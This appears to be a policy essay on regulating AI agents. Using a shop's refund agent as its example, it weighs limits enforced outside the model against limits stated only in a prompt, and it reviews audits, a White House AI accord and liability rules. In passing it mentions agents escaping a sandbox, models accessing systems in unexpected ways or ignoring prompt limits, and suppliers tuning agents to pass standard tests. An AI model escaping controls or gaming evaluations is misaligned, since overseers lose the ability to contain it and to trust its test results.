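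The retailer Target passed an assessment against the card industry's security standard in September 2013. Within three months, attackers had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it. In 2015 Verizon, which investigates such breaches, reported that none of the breached companies it had examined over ten years fully complied with the standard at the time of the breach. Controls may well have lapsed after the assessments. But investigators who know a breach happened look harder than an assessor on a routine visit, so some of the faults may already have existed when the companies were assessed.

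### Does certification lead to fewer breaches?

Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, compared US hospitals that had attested to meeting federal standards for electronic records, which include security requirements, with similar hospitals that had not. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but the improvement did not continue in the following year. Accidental breaches by insiders rose in the short term and fell later. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders. Attesting seems to have helped somewhat, though hospitals matched on recorded characteristics may still have differed in other ways.

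A certificate that is easy to get can attract untrustworthy applicants. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did little to check its applicants. Similarly, if an insurer gave a discount to every shop that ticked "enforced", the shops with the weakest limits on their AI agents might be the most eager to tick it.

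Penalties for false statements can discourage this. Under the US False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a contractor that makes a false claim for payment knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

MORSECORP, a defence contractor, reported a score of 104 to the Defense Department in January 2021 for its compliance with NIST's security requirements. The scale runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142, but the company did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. In another case settled that year, the Justice Department alleged that Georgia Tech had submitted a score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment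 that did not match any system used for the contract.

A supplier would run a similar risk if it told an agency that its refund limit was enforced, knowing that the limit was only a sentence in a prompt. As with an insurer's questionnaire, though, "enforced" would need a clear meaning. The settlements also don't show how many false attestations go unnoticed. Insurers such as Travelers, which went to court over a customer's claim about multi-factor login, usually investigate only after a loss.

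### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, quotes a public comment that market incentives probably favour lax audits. The best evidence on this comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

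The researchers changed the audit rules for a random half of the plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, we can't separate the effect of the payment method from the effect of the repeated measurements. Repeating a measurement would be much easier for an agent's payment limit than for a chimney, because a second assessor can send the same $5,000 request.

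Auditors are concerned that vendors are flooding the market with promises of faster, cheaper security audit reports, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. The vendors sell software that collects audit evidence, and some also have business arrangements with the auditors. Another article in the journal warns that accountants risk their independence if such an arrangement limits their power to set the scope, obtain evidence or report faults. The journal also reports that the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, planned to give extra attention from June 2026 to accountants' reviews of other firms' SOC 2 work.

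In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a compliance automation startup, of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without real scrutiny, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The evidence allegedly included board meetings and tests that never took place. Development Corporate cites an analysis that found identical passages, including the same grammatical errors, in 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports. Delve disputes the accusations. It attributes the similarities to standard industry templates and says the auditors are independent and accredited.

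Auditors use templates, so shared wording alone does not prove that nobody did the tests, but a reader of such a report cannot easily tell whether anyone did. A report on the refund agent would be more useful if it listed each request the assessor sent, when it was sent and how the payment system responded, because the insurer could then compare these records with the shop's logs or repeat the requests.

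### The White House commitments

The largest AI developers will soon have outside auditors too. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on the most advanced models, a company team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The controls should, among other things, keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

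The companies agreed on dates at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

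The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, and its dated commitments do not include publishing their findings. An auditor hired on time may start a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit against. Desai objects that the accord does not define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm, Schellman, sells such assessments and would benefit from strict qualifications, but her objection is valid. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or limit the audit to the controls most likely to pass.

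The commitments also leave open whether a control has to work outside the model. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that internal controls should "monitor the alignment of models" so that the models do not access systems in unexpected ways. A company could pursue that aim through further training, a classifier, a sandbox or all three. An auditor would have to test each differently, and a report that only called the controls "effective" would not show which of them the model could ignore.

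It is also unclear whether auditors would get the access they need. Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders cannot reliably check leading developers' safety and security claims. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that Fortune (2026) describes as working on standards for AI audits. To assess a sandbox like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from, an auditor would need its network settings, the credentials inside it and permission to attack it. The accord would not give the shop's insurer this access for the refund agent, because it covers the companies that train and deploy the most advanced models and places no duty on the shop.

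## How could a rule use the distinction, and should it?

A legislature could require companies to enforce certain limits on an agent before deploying it. It could instead let them choose the kind of control and have that choice affect what they owe after a loss. Or it could make them pay for any harm the agent does, whichever kind of control they used.

The shop bears most of the loss from a wrongful refund, so it already has a reason to prevent one. The case for legal rules is stronger when other people bear the loss. Suppose the shop's agent can also charge customers' cards, for example for replacement parts, and the shop wants no refund or charge above $500.

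### Mandates, broad and narrow

The broadest rule would require an enforced control for every limit a company sets for its agent. The shop would move its $500 limit into the payment system, but no exact check can apply "do not mislead the customer". The easiest way to comply would be to delete that instruction from the prompt, since the rule covers only limits the company sets, and this would leave customers worse off. Lawmakers could avoid this by accepting checks made by a second model, but the rule would guarantee very little if any model qualified, however weak.

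A narrower mandate would cover only actions that are severe, irreversible and possible to specify exactly. Checks cost money, so it makes sense to require them only where the harm is serious. If a company can undo a mistake, an alert soon afterwards may be enough. An exact check can block only what it can detect. Deleting a customer database that has no backup meets all three conditions, whereas sending a defamatory email fails the last one. For payments, the supplier would have to sell the agent with a spending limit enforced outside the model, and the software would refuse to move money until the shop had set the amount.

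Yao proposes a wider standard of care for developers, the "Reasonable Agent" standard, which courts could apply after an accident. The agent must describe any high-risk action and get the user's confirmation before taking it. It must also show how certain its recommendations are and where they come from, and check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The developer or deployer must keep tamper-evident logs.

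An action is high-risk under this standard if it is irreversible, affects a third party, involves significant money or has legal consequences. The standard would therefore cover the sponsorship an agent promised in Davos, which the narrow mandate would miss. Read literally, it would also cover most emails a customer-service agent sends, because customers are third parties. If staff had to confirm each one, a shop would have little reason to use an agent.

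Yao argues that a court can verify these features without statistics, by examining code, logs and the interface. That is true of a confirmation step, but less so of a confidence estimate, which can be present but wrong. Yao adds that when users turn confirmation off, an informed and specific waiver may shift some of the fault to them, but a supplier could not treat "send replies autonomously" as permission to defame somebody.

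### Who should carry the duty?

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies principal-agent theory, the economic study of problems that arise when one party acts for another. An employer can motivate an employee with pay, watch the work and threaten dismissal. Kolt argues that such methods may not work on AI agents, which act at great speed and make decisions that nobody can interpret. That argument favours limits that hold regardless of what the agent is trying to do.

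Kolt also warns against copying the law of agency too literally. A principal is often liable only for agents it controls, and Kolt quotes a passage saying that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate." Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. These criteria can point to different companies. The shop controls its payment system, while the model's developer cannot see the shop's settings but has far more money.

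Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to rules that tend to place liability on the richest defendant. Its example is Manus, a Chinese startup's agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Ball argues that anyone Manus harmed would find Anthropic by far the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed. A duty tied to a particular action, such as making a payment, reduces this problem, because only a company with access to the payment system can limit the payments.

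It also helps with Ball's worry about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ball argues that any liability regime would in practice hold their developers strictly liable, because a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can always add more safeguards. But a $500 limit in the shop's payment system works equally well with either kind of model.

EU law currently requires little of deployers on misuse. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), their main duty on this under the AI Act is to follow the instructions that come with a high-risk system, and they don't have to anticipate that someone might hijack an agent. So if the supplier's instructions require a limit set outside the model, the deployer of a high-risk agent has to set one.

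### A presumption against companies without the limit

The law could presume negligence or a product defect when a company lacks an enforced control, instead of requiring the company to install one. The presumption would apply if a harmed customer showed that an exact check could have blocked the agent's action at reasonable cost, and that the defendant could have installed the check but did not. The defendant could respond with test results showing that its prompt almost never failed, or with evidence that the check would not have prevented this loss.

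American courts already have a similar tool, *res ipsa loquitur*, which presumes negligence when an accident is of a kind that normally doesn't happen without it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) gives the example of Toyota cars that accelerated without warning. In 2013 a federal court in California let the claims proceed although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the exact software fault. A statute would have to settle whether an agent normally exceeds its prompt only through somebody's negligence, because that is debatable.

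A defendant would struggle to defend itself by arguing that it could not have foreseen exactly how its agent would fail. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a company need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm.

Yao would also shift the burden of proof onto a company that controlled the logs but kept them poorly. Otherwise a supplier could claim that its limit had been working and blame the missing record on a technical fault.

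The shop would probably enforce its limit with a payment check, because that costs less than running the thousands of trials needed to show that the prompt is reliable. A supplier with a very reliable model and many customers to share the expense might pay for the trials instead, but it couldn't if the rule required enforced controls.

### Safe harbours and the harm they leave out

Proposals to make software companies liable for insecure products often pair a minimum standard with a safe harbour. *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2024) explains that the US government's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy did so. Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability* recommends a minimum standard of definite rules about the product and a safe harbour for companies with a sound development process. A proposal in Lawfare would make a company automatically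 liable for listed worst practices and automatically immune if it followed listed best practices. For agents, the list of worst practices might include giving a model unlimited access to a payment system.

A safe harbour offers little to a company that already faces no liability. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter, notes that software developers routinely disclaim all liability in their contracts. A safe harbour would therefore lead few suppliers to enforce limits unless the law also restricted those disclaimers or gave harmed customers another way to sue.

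Ball proposes a safe harbour for developers of the most advanced models. The government would license private bodies to set standards and audit the developers that opted in. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body lost its licence, every developer certified by that body would lose protection, which would discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body. The scheme would not protect the shop.

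Several states already limit the liability of companies that maintain security programmes. Ohio's Data Protection Act (2018) gives a company a defence to tort claims over a data breach if it maintained a written programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Connecticut passed a weaker version in 2021, which protects a company with a qualifying programme from punitive damages but still requires it to compensate the people it harmed. Texas did the same in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, with simpler requirements for the smallest. All three laws concern data breaches, so none would cover a wrongful charge to a customer's card.

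The difference between Ohio's approach and Connecticut's matters because a single control rarely prevents all the harm. Suppose that, without controls, the shop's agent would wrongly charge customers $100,000 a year (all figures here are invented). A cap on each charge costs $10,000 a year and prevents $70,000 of that. The other $30,000 comes from smaller charges to the wrong people. A second check, which compares the card with the order, would cost another $8,000 a year and prevent $20,000 of that.

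A full safe harbour for companies with the cap would reduce the shop's liability to zero. The second check would then cost the shop $8,000 and save it nothing, so the shop would not buy it, even though no other company could reduce the harm. Customers would bear the whole $30,000.

Suppose instead that the cap creates only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Customers can overcome it by showing that the second check was cheap and would have protected them. If they recover 60% of the harm the check would have prevented, the shop pays 0.6 × $20,000 = $12,000, which is more than the check costs.

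| Rule | Shop's yearly cost with the cap only | Shop's yearly cost with both checks | Shop's cheaper choice | Harm that customers then bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full safe harbour for the cap | $10,000 | $18,000 | Cap only | $30,000 |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | $22,000 | $18,000 | Both | $10,000 |
| Strict liability | $40,000 | $28,000 | Both | $0, because the shop pays for the remaining $10,000 |

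The presumption works only if customers recover at least 40% of their losses ($8,000 ÷ $20,000). Otherwise, the shop would again do without the second check. Few people sue over a wrongful charge of $60, so a presumption for small losses would probably need class actions or a regulator that can sue on customers' behalf.

A safe harbour can also limit liability instead of removing it. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes capping a deployer's liability at a bond posted in advance, but only for conduct that a hard check can confirm stayed within the agreed limits. With a $50,000 bond, the shop could still have to pay the full $30,000, so it would have a reason to buy the second check. One of Ball's alternatives instead protects a developer only when an incident causes less than a set amount of damage, for example $500 million. That keeps developers liable for catastrophes, but the same design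 would protect the shop from liability for all its everyday mistakes.

A full safe harbour would also weaken insurers' influence, because the reach of liability determines how far they can act as regulators (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025).

### Disclosure only

Colorado has moved toward disclosure. Its 2024 AI law would have required risk-management programmes and impact assessments for AI used in important decisions, such as those on jobs and loans, but the state replaced the law in May 2026, before those duties took effect. From January 1, 2027, developers must tell deployers what a system is intended for, what its known limitations are, and how to use and review it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Deployers must tell people when they use such a system, and people who receive an adverse decision can ask for a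 human review.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that Colorado's new AI law requires no governance programme. The law divides liability by fault and makes developers liable only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract.

The law does not cover the shop's agent, but a similar law could require the supplier to state whether the $500 limit holds if the model ignores it. The shop could then choose another supplier or build its own limit. Insurers and government buyers would also have a clear answer on file. Disclosure does much less for the customer whose card the agent charges, because she did not choose the agent and probably would not read a notice about its architecture.

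### How the shop would respond

Strict liability would not require a court to judge the shop's controls. The shop would pay for any harm its agent caused, so it would enforce the limit whenever enforcement cost less than the harm it prevented. Dickinson regards strict liability, res ipsa loquitur and leaving the law alone as workable options for AI systems that injure people, but does not choose between them.

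| Rule | Who bears the duty? | What would the shop probably do? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate for every limit | Supplier and shop | Enforce the $500 limit and delete vaguer rules from the prompt |
| Mandate for severe, irreversible and exactly specifiable actions | The supplier provides the limit and the shop sets it | Set the limit and keep the vaguer rules |
| Presumption of defect or negligence | Whichever company could have installed the limit | Enforce the limit, unless the supplier has strong test results |
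| Full safe harbour | Nobody, but only companies with the limit get protection | Enforce the listed limit and possibly nothing else |
| Disclosure only | The supplier, and the shop where customers must be told | Compare suppliers, then decide |
| Strict liability | Whichever company the law makes liable | Enforce the limit if it costs less than the harm it prevents |

### Why treat the two kinds of control differently?

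The strongest practical reason for a rule to use the distinction is that an outsider can check an enforced limit with a few direct requests. To judge a prompt, a court would need the results of thousands of trials on the model involved, which the supplier may have replaced since the accident.

A rule that uses the distinction also places the duty on a company that can carry it out. The company that runs the payment system can stop a $5,000 charge without predicting what the model will do with an unusual message. Customers and judges can't predict that, and often the model's developer can't either.

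The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer who had permission to use a licence plate database searched it for personal reasons, against his department's policy. The court held 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the federal computer crime law, because he was entitled to obtain the information, even if not for that purpose. The majority partly wanted to avoid criminalising millions of ordinary computer users, so the case doesn't decide how civil law should treat agents. Still, a company that gives its agent access to everything and writes a policy about what it may open can't assume that the law will treat the policy as a restriction on access.

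### False assurance and box-ticking

An enforced limit can make a company careless about everything the limit does not cover, such as wrongful charges of $450. A legal rule would increase this risk if it let the shop advertise its agent as certified or safe. Lawmakers can reduce the risk by naming the action in the rule ("no charge above the set amount goes through") and by leaving companies liable for everything else, as a rebuttable presumption does.

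A company might also install a control that meets the definition but achieves nothing. Confirmation steps are the most likely example, because experiments with coding agents have found approval fatigue. Yao concedes that the proposed standard has this weakness. A rule should therefore reserve confirmation for rare, serious actions and allow a court to consider how often staff refused requests.

If a standard is voluntary, suppliers may ignore it. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025) observes that good standards for secure coding have existed for years but companies do not use them systematically, because nobody enforces them. Some perfunctory compliance with a mandatory standard may be acceptable if the alternative is a voluntary one that most suppliers ignore.

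### Rules that freeze a technique

Dickinson warns that a law written for one technology may be useless by the time it takes effect, and that agencies find outdated rules hard to change. The warning applies most to definite rules, such as a speed limit. A broad standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, lets courts adapt but makes it harder to know in advance what is allowed. Montana tried such a standard for daytime driving in 1995, and its supreme court struck it down as too vague in 1998.

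Regulators face a related choice between a *design standard*, which prescribes how to build something, and a *performance standard*, which prescribes the result. A law requiring every agent to use a particular kind of gateway would be a design standard, and engineers might soon develop something better. A performance standard might instead allow the agent to exceed its limit in no more than one conversation in 1,000.

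Performance standards are usually more flexible, but they depend on good measurement. New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with required results, such as keeping water out. Builders adopted cheaper designs that leaked, and a 2009 report by the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that the leaks affected about 42,000 homes, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. In a 2003 study of the episode, the political scientist Peter May stressed that flexible regulation needs strong accountability. Companies can also game the tests used to measure performance. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. A supplier could likewise tune its agent to the conversations in a standard test.

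A good rule for agents would specify what the control must achieve rather than what the model must do. For example, it could require the payment system to reject any charge above the shop's limit, whatever the agent sends. A supplier could comply by using a gateway, a restricted credential or a method not yet invented, and a tester could expose a failure on a given route by submitting one charge above the limit. The US rule on brokers' orders takes much the same approach. The list of actions that need a limit would still go out of date, but more slowly than a list of products, because people will want to prevent large unauthorised payments for as long as agents can make them.

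### Small firms

Any duty with a fixed cost burdens a small shop more than a bank. Colorado's new law has no exemption for small deployers, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, although the law it replaced had one. An exemption would be a poor solution for agents, because a small shop's agent can empty a customer's account as easily as a bank's agent can, and many small shops could not pay the customer back.

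It would be better to put most of the duty on suppliers, who can spread the cost of building the controls over all their customers. A rule could also help by scaling its requirements to the size of the business, as Texas's data-breach law does.

Dickinson raises the harder problem that large technology companies tend to shape technology laws to suit themselves. A big supplier could lobby for a definition of "enforced" that only its own platform met. A rule that describes the required result instead of the product would make that more difficult, but a well-funded lobbyist could still push for certification that small suppliers can't afford.

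### The model's own training

If the law rewarded only enforced limits, developers might spend less on teaching models to follow instructions. That would be a serious loss, because training is the main protection for the many rules that no exact check can enforce. For example, customers need a limit on what a model can charge them, but they also need the model not to mislead them, which depends mainly on training.

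A presumption avoids most of this danger if the defendant can rebut it with evidence of a low failure rate, because better training would then help the defendant in court. For harm that no exact check could have stopped, the court would need another test. Dickinson describes one from the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, which treats an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the people and AI systems doing the same task. A developer could meet that test only with a good model, but the test would be expensive to apply because it requires measuring how much harm everyone else causes.

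### Would strict liability make the distinction unnecessary?

Requiring suppliers to compensate everyone their agents harm might be enough for large companies. A supplier that could afford the compensation would have good reason to find the cheapest effective mix of prompts, training and enforced limits. Courts would not have to define "enforced", which is an advantage over rules that depend on the type of control.

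The argument fails for a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the shop has a 2% yearly chance of an attack that costs its customers $400,000, and a payment check that would prevent most of the loss costs $4,500 a year. The expected harm is $8,000 a year. But if the shop's assets are worth only $50,000, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is 2% of $50,000, or $1,000 a year. It would skip the check even under strict liability, unless a narrow mandate required it.

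Strict liability also leaves the supplier and the shop to divide the cost of compensation. If their contract doesn't say how, the distinction between enforced and instructed controls would matter again in that dispute.

Lawmakers could combine strict liability with compulsory insurance, which would protect customers when a shop has no money. The insurer would then bear most of the $8,000 expected loss, so before setting a premium it would want to know which system rejects a $5,000 charge.
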